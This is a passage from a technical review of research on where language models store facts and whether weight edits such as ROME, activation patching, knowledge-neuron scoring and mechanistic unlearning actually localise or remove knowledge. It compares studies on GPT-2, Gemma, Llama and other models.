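Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that those layers store facts. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Researchers changed the weights at this site, and the model now gives the new answer.
2. Such a change would succeed only if the site stored the old fact.
3. Therefore, the site stored the old fact.

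The editing experiment establishes the first premise, but the second is an assumption. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the same reasoning in much other research on the inner workings of language models. Researchers choose a site by some rule of thumb and intervene there. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, they count that as evidence that they chose the right site.

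The argument could also work with the weaker premise that edits succeed more often at layers that store the fact than at other layers. The larger that difference, the stronger the evidence from a successful edit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher is 20% confident that a layer stores a fact. If edits succeed 99% of the time at layers that store the fact and 10% of the time elsewhere, a success should raise that confidence to 71%. If they succeed 97% of the time elsewhere, it should rise only to 20.3%. In Hase and colleagues' tests, ROME looked more like the second case, since it succeeded at almost every layer except the last.

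### Patching along a single direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an intervention can succeed at a site that doesn't normally carry the information. They study a narrower kind of activation patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let a be the activation to change, b the matching activation from another prompt, and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

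a + (v · b − v · a) v

The patch can change the answer only if a and b differ along v and a change along v can affect the output. A direction that the model uses to represent the city would meet both conditions. But v can also meet them if it is a mixture of two unrelated directions. a and b differ along the first, but the rest of the model ignores that difference. A change along the second could affect the output, but a and b have the same value along it, so it is normally inactive.

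Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output always equals the input. The network ignores h₁, while h₂ is always zero and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches activations from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

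| Direction v | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), which is h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), which is h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), which is h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and the patch turns this difference into an increase of 2 in both h₁ and h₂. The increase in h₁ has no effect on the output, but the network doubles the increase in h₂, which adds the missing 4. The output is the same as if the patch had changed h₃, although h₃ is still 1.

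Transformer MLPs have many dimensions available for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, the second weight matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in the task where GPT-2 small has to work out whether John gave the book to Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for one that controls which name the model prefers. In the MLP of layer 8, patching along the direction they found reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% when they kept just the part of the direction that the weight matrix responds to. Patching the whole MLP activation made the right name slightly more likely. In the residual stream, by contrast, the reduction was 140.7% for the full direction and 127.5%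 without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. (A reduction above 100% means that the preference reverses on average.)

They could even find a working direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and its effect was stronger than before. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about names, so a successful patch along a single direction can't show that an MLP learned to represent names.

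The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues searched the MLPs for directions that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using activations from a sentence about the Colosseum. They found directions that worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the weight matrix ignores. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

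### From a patch to a weight edit

A patch lasts for one run of the model, while ROME changes the weights permanently. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every fact patch of this kind, some rank-one weight edit changes the MLP's output at the patched token in the same way.

The proof uses ROME's own formula. Let k be the MLP's vector of coefficients at the last subject token, which ROME uses as the key. The patch changes the MLP's output at that token by

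d = (v · b − v · k) W v

The formula can make the weight matrix return any chosen value for k, including Wk + d, the output under the patch. In the tiny network, W is the row (0, 2, 1), k is (1, 0, 1), and the patch changes the output by 4. With ROME's matrix C set to the identity, the edit adds (2, 0, 2) to the weights. The new weights (2, 2, 3) return 5 for k, partly because the weight on h₁ is now 2 instead of 0.

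The guarantee covers only the patched token, because a change to the weights also affects every other token and prompt. Makelov and colleagues therefore tested the edits and found that they changed the model's predictions in almost the same way as the patches did.

They also started from ROME edits and, for each one, calculated the closest equivalent intervention on activations along one direction, without requiring v to have length 1. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the edits and interventions had very similar effects on the new answer and disturbed the MLP's output by similar amounts. When they removed the part of v that the original weight matrix ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. This drop is partly a result of the calculation, which uses the ignored part to imitate the way ROME recognises the subject, so removing that part also removes most of the recognition.

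The proof that a matching edit exists doesn't depend on that result. Wherever a one-direction patch can change the answer, a rank-one edit can too, even if the layer played no part in recalling the old fact. Makelov and colleagues expect this to be true of most MLPs that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream, though they tested only two tasks. They don't object to such edits, because the purpose of editing is to change the model, but they think it is a mistake to conclude from a successful edit that the layer had stored the fact. Their account gives a mechanism for Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME works in layers with weak traces, and it fits the idea that an edit can override what other layers add.

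### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading patches an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject that name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the patches as ordinary discoveries about how a network represents information.

Their main objection is that a direction the model really uses can fail the test of removing its ignored part. Activations on real inputs usually vary in some directions that the next weight matrix ignores, so even a direction the model uses can have a large ignored part. Their example is h₃ in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. It splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along h₃ gives an output of 5, but patching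 with only the second part gives 1.8, so h₃ fails the test.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part at its original length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, and h₃ passes. But the mixture of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Without rescaling, both fail, so neither version of the test can separate the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2 small, the test did separate the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction, and patching the whole MLP gave another reason to doubt the MLP direction.

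Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. In the John and Mary task, patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the prediction, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect is still large for a single component, because three components like it would be enough to change the prediction together.

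The objection is stronger for facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just produce the other prompt's answer, and would probably fail on any other pair. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

This weakens any claim that the direction represents a landmark's city, but it doesn't support the argument that a successful edit shows where a fact was stored. ROME also searches for a value vector separately for each fact. If fitting an intervention to one fact is enough to make it work in many layers, its success is weak evidence about what any of those layers stored. Wu and colleagues don't defend the argument from editing to storage. They agree that directions of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe will be common in MLPs, and they found in their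 own experiments that the MLPs held hardly any information about the position of the names.

### Optimised edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch compared interventions at chosen sites with interventions at random ones to test how much an intervention's success reveals about its site. Their experiment steered a model towards truthful answers rather than changing a stored fact.

They built on inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that adds a vector to the outputs of a few attention heads while the model writes its answer. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. They took their questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

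ITI trains a probe on each head's activations to distinguish truthful answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. The vector for each head is based on the difference between its average activations for truthful and for false answers. Wang and Veitch scored the model's answers by multiplying a truthfulness rating by an informativeness rating, so that the model couldn't score well by avoiding the question.

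They compared the chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The chosen heads did significantly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect. This difference may not show that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads, because ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. If a head's activations hardly distinguish truthful answers from false ones, its vector may be mostly noise, so the random heads might have failed because of poor vectors.

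To rule this out, Wang and Veitch searched for the best intervention at each set of heads. They trained the added vectors to raise the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones, and let each vector's strength depend on the input. For comparison, they trained an intervention on all the heads in the same way.

| Heads | Usual ITI vectors | Optimised vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 chosen with probes | Clearly better than random heads | About as good as intervening on all heads |
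| 16 drawn at random | Often no noticeable effect | Often as good as the chosen heads |
| One drawn at random | Not reported | As good as intervening on all heads for 5 of 24 heads |

The random sets in the second row were the same in both columns, so only the quality of the vectors differed. None of the five successful single heads had a very accurate probe. If the sample of 24 was typical, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would each be enough on their own. Location still made some difference, because the other 19 heads didn't do as well, but the results didn't identify one special site.

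The chosen heads kept a small advantage when the model had to pick from a fixed list of answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may affect the model's knowledge more than the text it generates, but they don't consider this rigorous evidence for a location.

The results don't show at how many layers an edit could change the Space Needle's city. Editing a fact is harder than steering, because the edit has to take effect for one subject and leave others alone, while a steering vector can push every answer in the same general direction. Random sites might therefore work less well for fact edits.

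The problem with the comparison still applies here. When researchers compare two sites, they also compare the edits they made there, so a poor edit can make a good site look bad. This affects Meng and colleagues' comparison of ROME with fine-tuned attention weights far more than their sweep over layers, in which they optimised a new value at each layer. Wang and Veitch's example shows that a successful intervention doesn't always reveal a location, but it covers only one model and one behaviour, so it can't show how often this happens.

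### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a sentence, and made a more specific claim about storage, that a few neurons express each fact. A neuron here is one coefficient in an MLP, so it belongs to one key and one value.

They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, the method that Meng and colleagues compared with tracing. The path runs from an activation of zero to the neuron's normal value w:

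score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here P′ is the gradient of the correct answer's probability P, and α runs from 0 to 1. The score equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero and the others are left unchanged. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15. Dai and colleagues treated neurons with scores above a threshold as candidates, and found that the activation of the resulting knowledge neurons correlated positively with the expression of the fact. In some case studies, they also used these neurons to update and erase facts.

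Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested whether such results really concern knowledge. They use "knowledge neuron thesis" for the broader idea that models recall facts through MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. This idea also underlies ROME.

They applied the same search to grammar, using pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", of which only one is correct. They looked for neurons with high scores across many sentences and adjusted the threshold until two to five remained.

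In BERT, this search identified one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The plural neuron appeared for every noun combined with "these" or "those", and never for nouns combined with "this" or "that". Setting it to zero made "these" and "those" less probable, along with plural words outside the search, such as "both" and "several". By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, the grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and their neurons were in the same upper layers.

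However, the plural neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the exact rules of grammar. Setting it to zero also made "scattered" less probable, although this word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", and is only more common with plurals. Setting such neurons to zero also had a limited effect, lowering BERT's accuracy on the sentence pairs by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

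Niu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may handle facts and grammar. Their causal traces of GPT-2 XL fit this suggestion less well, because the MLPs had their strongest effects on subject-verb agreement in layers 30 to 35, far above the early site for facts. They reply that many traces of individual facts also lack a clear division between early MLPs and late attention.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a further problem with the scoring method, which it applied to 20 factual prompts in layer 11 of a GPT-style model. If the neurons stored individual facts, the 20 highest-scoring neurons should have differed from prompt to prompt, but eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to a group of 27 neurons that the paper interprets as controlling the flow of information, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

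Three of the eight recurring neurons (1611, 2044 and 2910) also appear in Niu and colleagues' results for GPT-2, where the search linked them to masculine words such as "himself". Both studies seem to have used the smallest version of GPT-2, judging by the layer and the number of neurons. If so, the method gives high scores to the same neurons for quite different tasks.

Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points, but it should have lowered the probability if those neurons stored the fact. A high score is supposed to mean that setting that neuron alone to zero lowers the probability, so either the neurons interact or the approximate scores were inaccurate. *Darkness Visible* concludes that the method doesn't distinguish influence from storage, and compares the neurons to a highway sign, which affects where drivers go without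 containing the destination. The sample is small, and the paper leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

### What ROME's failures show

Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to statements that should change along with the edited one. The edits again worked in only one direction. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

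They repeated these tests with 937 edits to capital cities and 568 edits to people's fields of work. For example, they changed the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics and checked whether the model then called him a linguist. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, ROME succeeded on the edited prompts at least 96% of the time, but much less often on the reversed and reworded ones.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that ROME changes only the link between particular words. This is a fair description of the edits, because ROME attaches the new value to the key for "toothache", and "tooth pain" produces a different key.

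The tests are weaker evidence about what the MLPs contained before the edit. ROME's failures show that an edit left related information unchanged, which could happen whether or not the edited layer had stored the fact. Suppose a library has one catalogue sorted by building and another sorted by city. If someone changes the Space Needle's city to Paris in the first catalogue, a reader who looks up Seattle in the second will still find the Space Needle listed. The edit is incomplete, even though the first catalogue did contain the old fact.

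### Stronger tests of storage

To show that layer 18 stores the Space Needle's location, researchers would first need to compare edits there with edits in other layers. They could make the same kind of edit in layers with weak traces and in randomly chosen layers, keeping the token and the number of edited weights the same. If editing layer 18 worked no better than editing a random layer, the result would give no reason to single out layer 18. Wang and Veitch argue that some uses require more than an advantage over random sites. For example, monitoring a behaviour by watching a few components requires knowing that the model can't produce the behaviour without them.

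Researchers would also have to optimise the edit separately at each site, tuning the search settings for each one rather than for one preferred layer. If almost every edit then succeeded, they could limit how much the weights may change until differences between the sites appeared. Even then, a layer might need only a small change for some reason other than storing the fact, such as a stronger influence on later layers.

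Finally, if layer 18 is the main store of the fact, removing the information there should make the model lose "Seattle", even in paraphrases, but leave it able to name the building's architect. The test would have to check for other layers that might compensate. Researchers could also measure what the other layers contribute after an edit. If those layers still promote "Seattle", the edit has outweighed the old fact without replacing it.

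## Does another way of locating facts choose better sites to edit?

Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the model's final answer. A component can score highly because it supplies the fact, or because it turns a fact from an earlier layer into the next word. If an edit changes only the second kind of component, the fact may stay in the model, and a different kind of question could still elicit it.

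Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested whether edits are more robust when made in the layers that supply the fact. They use "output tracing" to mean methods that score components only by their effect on the output. They instead look for the fact-lookup layers, where MLPs add a subject's attributes to its representation before attention extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

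### Finding the fact-lookup layers

Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For output tracing, they used causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching.

Guo and colleagues found the fact-lookup layers in two ways, depending on the dataset. For the simpler one, the *Fact Finding* dataset of 1,567 athletes and three sports, they trained a probe on the activations after each layer to predict an athlete's sport. They chose the layers where the probe's accuracy rose quickly, because the model seems to be adding the sport to the athlete's representation there. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. Some attention heads above layer 2 also affected what the probes could decode, but they edited only the MLPs.

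The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such a probe, so they used path patching, which corrupts what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. It took two steps:

1. They corrupted the direct path from each attention head and MLP to the model's output. If this greatly changed the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, they counted the component as part of the extraction mechanism.
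2. They corrupted the paths from each MLP to the extraction mechanism. The MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02 became the fact-lookup layers.

The second step still measures an effect on the output, but only the part that passes through the extraction mechanism. For CounterFact, the method therefore differs less from output tracing than one would expect from their names.

### The edits and the baselines

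Guo and colleagues edited sets of 16 or 64 facts by fine-tuning only the chosen components. Their loss rewarded the new answers, the correct answers to other facts, and good predictions on ordinary text. In the main athlete task, they changed the sport of each athlete in the set to one of the two wrong sports. Other tasks reassigned every player of one sport to golf, replaced CounterFact answers with false ones, or made the model forget a sport without teaching it a new answer.

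They also fine-tuned randomly chosen components, randomly chosen MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The fact-lookup sites had the same number of trainable parameters as the output-tracing and random sites, so any advantage over those sites can't come from having more weights to change.

On the prompts used for training, the choice of site hardly mattered. For 16 CounterFact edits in Gemma-7B, with the best of the tested learning rates for each site, the results were:

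| Trained components | New answers given | Other facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 100% | 98.2% |
| Whole model | 100% | 98.8% |

### Asking the question in another format

Guo and colleagues then tested the edited facts with multiple-choice questions. A model might answer these using different components from those it uses to complete a sentence, so editing the usual extraction components might not change its answers.

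Among edits to individual athletes, only the fact-lookup edits carried over to multiple choice to any meaningful extent. Models with these edits chose the new sport more than 40% more often than models edited at other sites. On CounterFact, fact-lookup edits also did best on multiple choice.

The clearest published figures come from a task in which a model is made to forget who plays basketball. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects using MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

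| Trained components | "Basketball", original prompt | "Basketball", multiple choice | Other facts correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
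| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The attribution-patching row most clearly shows the problem with output tracing. The model never completed the original prompt with the right sport, but it picked that sport in about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. The random-components row provides little evidence about robustness, because that training barely worked even on the original prompt.

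Each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing about the athletes would choose basketball about 25% of the time. Training all MLPs or the whole model brought the result close to that level. The 11.0% for fact lookup is below it, but the model may have learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which was wrong for every athlete in the set, so the lower result doesn't mean that more knowledge disappeared.

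The side effects differed less. Fact lookup had the best MMLU score in the table, but all the scores were within 1.8 points of each other. On CounterFact, edits at other sites changed the answers about neighbouring subjects slightly more often.

### Relearning and leftover knowledge

If an edit removes the facts, teaching the model some of them again shouldn't bring back the rest. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes whose facts had been edited, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the original answers for that second half after output-tracing edits, but about 20% after fact-lookup edits.

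According to the appendix, editing without localisation (training the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs) was competitive with fact lookup on the relearning test. The test is therefore better evidence against output tracing than for fact lookup.

The test also works only for this task. When the edit changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining the model on half of the players restored the right answer for the other half, whichever site had been edited, because the model could infer it from the pattern. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7% of the answers, so the test could barely distinguish between the sites.

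Guo and colleagues also looked for the original facts inside the edited models. They trained probes on athletes whose facts they hadn't edited, then applied them to athletes whose facts they had. After output-tracing edits, the probes identified the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers. After fact-lookup edits, they identified the original sport less often, and the new sport earlier and more consistently.

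Part of this difference follows from where the edits were made. Changing the weights of layer 20 can't alter the model's state after layer 5, so a probe at layer 5 will still find the original sport. Fact-lookup edits change the early layers, and Guo and colleagues chose those layers with the same kind of probe. The result confirms that late edits leave the fact available in earlier layers, but it isn't an independent test of whether fact lookup is the best way to choose where to edit. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs was again competitive with fact lookup.

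### Where fact lookup only ties

The advantage was largest for individual athletes and for multiple-choice questions about CounterFact. When the edit changed a whole sport to golf, most sites performed about equally, with fact lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues edited CounterFact in four successive batches of 16, fact lookup was best on multiple choice, but random components did better on paraphrases.

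Another attack optimised vectors at the end of the prompt to recover the original answers. It mostly failed, regardless of where the edit was made. For athletes in Gemma-2-9B, it recovered more than 60% of the answers after output-tracing edits and less than 40% after fact-lookup edits, but recovery was also below 40% after training all MLPs or the whole model.

Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they set selected weights to zero instead of fine-tuning them. For basketball, when output tracing selected the weights, far fewer had to be zeroed to stop the model from answering the original prompt correctly, but only fact lookup made the model forget in multiple-choice questions as well. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, a workshop version of the work by Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), likewise reports that automated localisation allows smaller edits that are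 much less robust. A small edit that works immediately can therefore be a sign that it has only changed how the model extracts the answer.

The same experiment tested whether edits at output-tracing sites mainly change the extraction mechanism, and the results support this only weakly. With causal tracing, the edit zeroed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs, 0.13% in the fact-lookup layers and 0.11% in the extraction heads. With attribution patching, it zeroed a clearly larger share of the weights in the extraction heads (0.60%) than in the fact-lookup layers (0.12%).

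Tuning may account for some of the differences between sites. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, without using the robustness tests to choose it. They reused these settings for the other sites, for example applying the causal tracing settings to random components. Wang and Veitch showed with attention heads that a site can look bad because the intervention there was poorly optimised.

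### The method or the layers?

Causal tracing and fact lookup can point to the same layers, even though the comparison seems to oppose them. The fact-lookup layers for athletes in Llama-3-8B are 2 to 8. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, *Moir* used causal tracing and arrived at layers 3 to 8.

The reason may be that Guo and colleagues gave each component a single tracing score, which doesn't separate the early site at the last subject token from the late site at the end of the prompt. In Gemma-7B, both output-tracing methods favoured late MLPs. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also highlighted some of the early fact-lookup layers. For one set of CounterFact edits, causal tracing selected 36.4% of the parameters in the fact-lookup layers, compared with 9.1% for attribution patching.

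Guo and colleagues' results therefore support editing early MLPs rather than late components. They aren't evidence against every edit based on a trace, since ROME and MEMIT already target early or middle MLPs. The results also don't show that probes or path patching find the best early layers. The random MLPs could come from any depth, so none of the baselines tests whether other early layers would have worked as well. A fairer control would edit the same number of randomly chosen MLPs from the lower part of the model.

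### A different measure of success

Guo and colleagues present their results as a more nuanced answer to Hase and colleagues, who found that traces hardly predict where an edit works best. The two sets of results are compatible. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on the rewrite score, and by a similar measure Guo and colleagues also found the sites about equally good. Guo and colleagues agree that output tracing is a poor guide, since editing at the sites it picked was often no better than updating the whole model, or worse.

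The measure of success changes to include robustness. Even when an edit produces the new answer, another question format, some retraining or a probe may still recover the old one. Robustness may also be a better measure for comparing sites, because rewrite scores on CounterFact are often close to their maximum, while multiple-choice results vary widely.

Hase and colleagues compared traces with edits fact by fact. Guo and colleagues instead chose one set of layers for a whole batch of facts, so their results don't show whether fact lookup finds the best layers for a particular fact. To test this, researchers would have to edit each fact separately at many layers and check whether fact-lookup scores predict which edits still work in other formats.

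Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, also warn that edits can be superficial. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, tested ROME with prompts that state the new answer, dispute it and then ask again. In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on all 120 prompts used for the edits and on 80% of paraphrases, but on only 36% of the prompts that expressed doubt about the new answer. When the prompt also asserted the old fact, success fell to 7%.

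Such failures don't necessarily show that the old fact is still in the weights. The second kind of prompt contains the old answer, so the model could copy it. Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because they list the old answer among the options. The relearning test avoids this problem by checking facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the retraining data.

### Editing at the relation instead of the subject

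ROME's new value applies whatever the prompt asks about the subject, so an edit can also change other facts the model gives about that subject. For example, after ROME edited a model to say that the footballer Marco Reus was a British citizen, the model also gave British answers to questions about his wife.

In *Relation Also Knows* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by tracing the relation. They added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "is a citizen of", left the subject clean, and restored single MLP or attention outputs. In GPT-2 XL, the average effect at the last relation token was 2.23 percentage points, compared with at most 0.06 points at any other position. GPT-J showed the same pattern, while the effects in Llama 2 7B were much smaller.

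The last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. A large effect is expected there, as it is at the late site in ordinary traces, so it doesn't show that this position stores the fact. Liu and colleagues also counted how many of the top 50 tokens at this position were possible answers to the relation. The share rose until about layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and they chose that layer for editing.

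Their method, RETS, collects ROME's key at the last relation token instead of the last subject token. By then, attention has brought in information about the subject, so the key can reflect both. But prompts about other people's citizenship produce similar keys, and an edit could change their answers too. To limit this, RETS adds keys from prompts with the same relation and different subjects to those it tries to preserve:

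W′ = W + Λ · ((C + KᵣKᵣᵀ)⁻¹k)ᵀ

The columns of Kᵣ are the added keys. The rest works as in ROME, with the same correction to the denominator of Λ. The table shows CounterFact scores, including a new test of whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Other subjects | Other facts about the subject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 78.4 |
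| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 | 82.1 |

RETS preserves the subject's other facts much better, but it scores about 20 to 25 points lower on paraphrases and somewhat lower on other subjects. The averages are almost the same, so neither site is better overall. Without the added keys, the score for other subjects in GPT-2 XL falls from 68.6 to 35.1. RETS also makes the text generated by GPT-2 XL and GPT-J less fluent.

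These results make sense if the choice of token determines which prompts trigger the edit. A key from the subject's name matches any question about that subject, while a key from the end of the prompt depends more on the wording and the relation. Someone editing a model might therefore choose the token according to which side effects they most want to avoid, even without knowing where the model stores the fact.

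In *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, Li, Chen and Wang (2024) also traced relations, but in prompts that ask how two things in a sentence are related. They chose layer 5 for a ROME edit instead of layer 17 and concluded that editing early layers works better. Paraphrase success was 41.07% at layer 5, 40.71% at layer 17 and 39.29% without any edit. The two layers differ by only two of the 560 records, far too few to support their conclusion. Neither edit carried over much to paraphrases.

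### Looking for the site after the edit

Causal tracing examines a model before it is edited, but Cao and colleagues compared models before and after editing to see which components produce the new answer. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt.

They scored each attention or MLP output at the last token by how much adding it to the residual stream changes the log-probability of an answer y:

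contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the state before the layer adds the output c. If adding c raises the probability of "Paris" from 10% to 20%, the contribution is log 2, or about 0.69. Cao and colleagues calculated how much each contribution changed after an edit, and averaged the changes over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each method.

In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLPs both helped suppress the old one. This was true even of ROME, which changes an MLP in an earlier layer. The result fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which attention extracts the answer in later layers. It also shows that the components that promote the new answer needn't be the ones the editor changed.

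Successes and failures have to differ somewhere, because the contributions add up to the total change in log-probability through the network, and some must be larger when the new answer becomes more probable. The layers these larger contributions come from are the informative part of the result. But Cao and colleagues measured only the last token, so they couldn't have seen an effect at the subject's name.

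They used these results to design MEGA, which changes the model's activations as it runs but not its weights. For each edit, MEGA learns a transformation from the activations typical of the old answer to those typical of the new one. It applies the transformation when a detector classifies a prompt as concerning the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA averaged 0.96 over five tests, compared with 0.62 for ROME. Most of the gap came from the prompts that express doubt. The two methods also differ in much more than location.

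Cao and colleagues also varied the range of layers, which gives a better test of the site. The table shows the average score for changing only the attention outputs and for changing the residual stream just after each layer added its attention output.

| Layers in GPT-2 XL | Attention outputs only | Residual stream after attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0.239 | 0.277 |
| 0 to 25 | 0.541 | 0.598 |
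| 15 to 40 (chosen range) | 0.898 | 0.958 |
| 20 to 36 | 0.839 | 0.952 |
| 22 to 47 | 0.862 | 0.956 |
| 31 to 47 | 0.593 | 0.958 |

For attention outputs alone, the range of layers Cao and colleagues chose was the best. For the residual stream, which MEGA uses, every range that reached layer 36 or beyond scored almost the same. SAKE, an older method that changes only the final layer, averaged 0.93. Attribution after the edit therefore helps rule out early layers for this kind of intervention, but a simple rule of intervening late would have done nearly as well.

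The best range of layers also depended on the task. On a dataset that tests related facts, Cao and colleagues used layers 31 to 47 of the same model, and MEGA and SAKE both averaged 0.50. In Llama 2 7B, ROME averaged 0.50 on that dataset and MEGA averaged 0.42.

### How current editors choose their layers

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir* uses it to select which MLP layers to edit: 9 to 14 in OLMo-2 7B, 3 to 8 in Llama 3.1 8B and 12 to 17 in Qwen3 8B. It applies both MEMIT and AlphaEdit at these layers, and tries several values for how strongly MEMIT protects old keys and for AlphaEdit's threshold. Its main comparisons keep the layers fixed, so the results don't show whether the traced layers were better than others.

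The comparisons concern C, the matrix that determines which keys an editor protects. Editors usually estimate C from Wikipedia, which contains little code or mathematical reasoning. *Moir* estimates it from text that the model generates itself, starting each passage with one random token. After AlphaEdit inserted 20,000 facts, Qwen3 8B solved 79.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, with *Moir*'s estimate and 10.9% with the Wikipedia estimate. The edited layers were the same in both cases.
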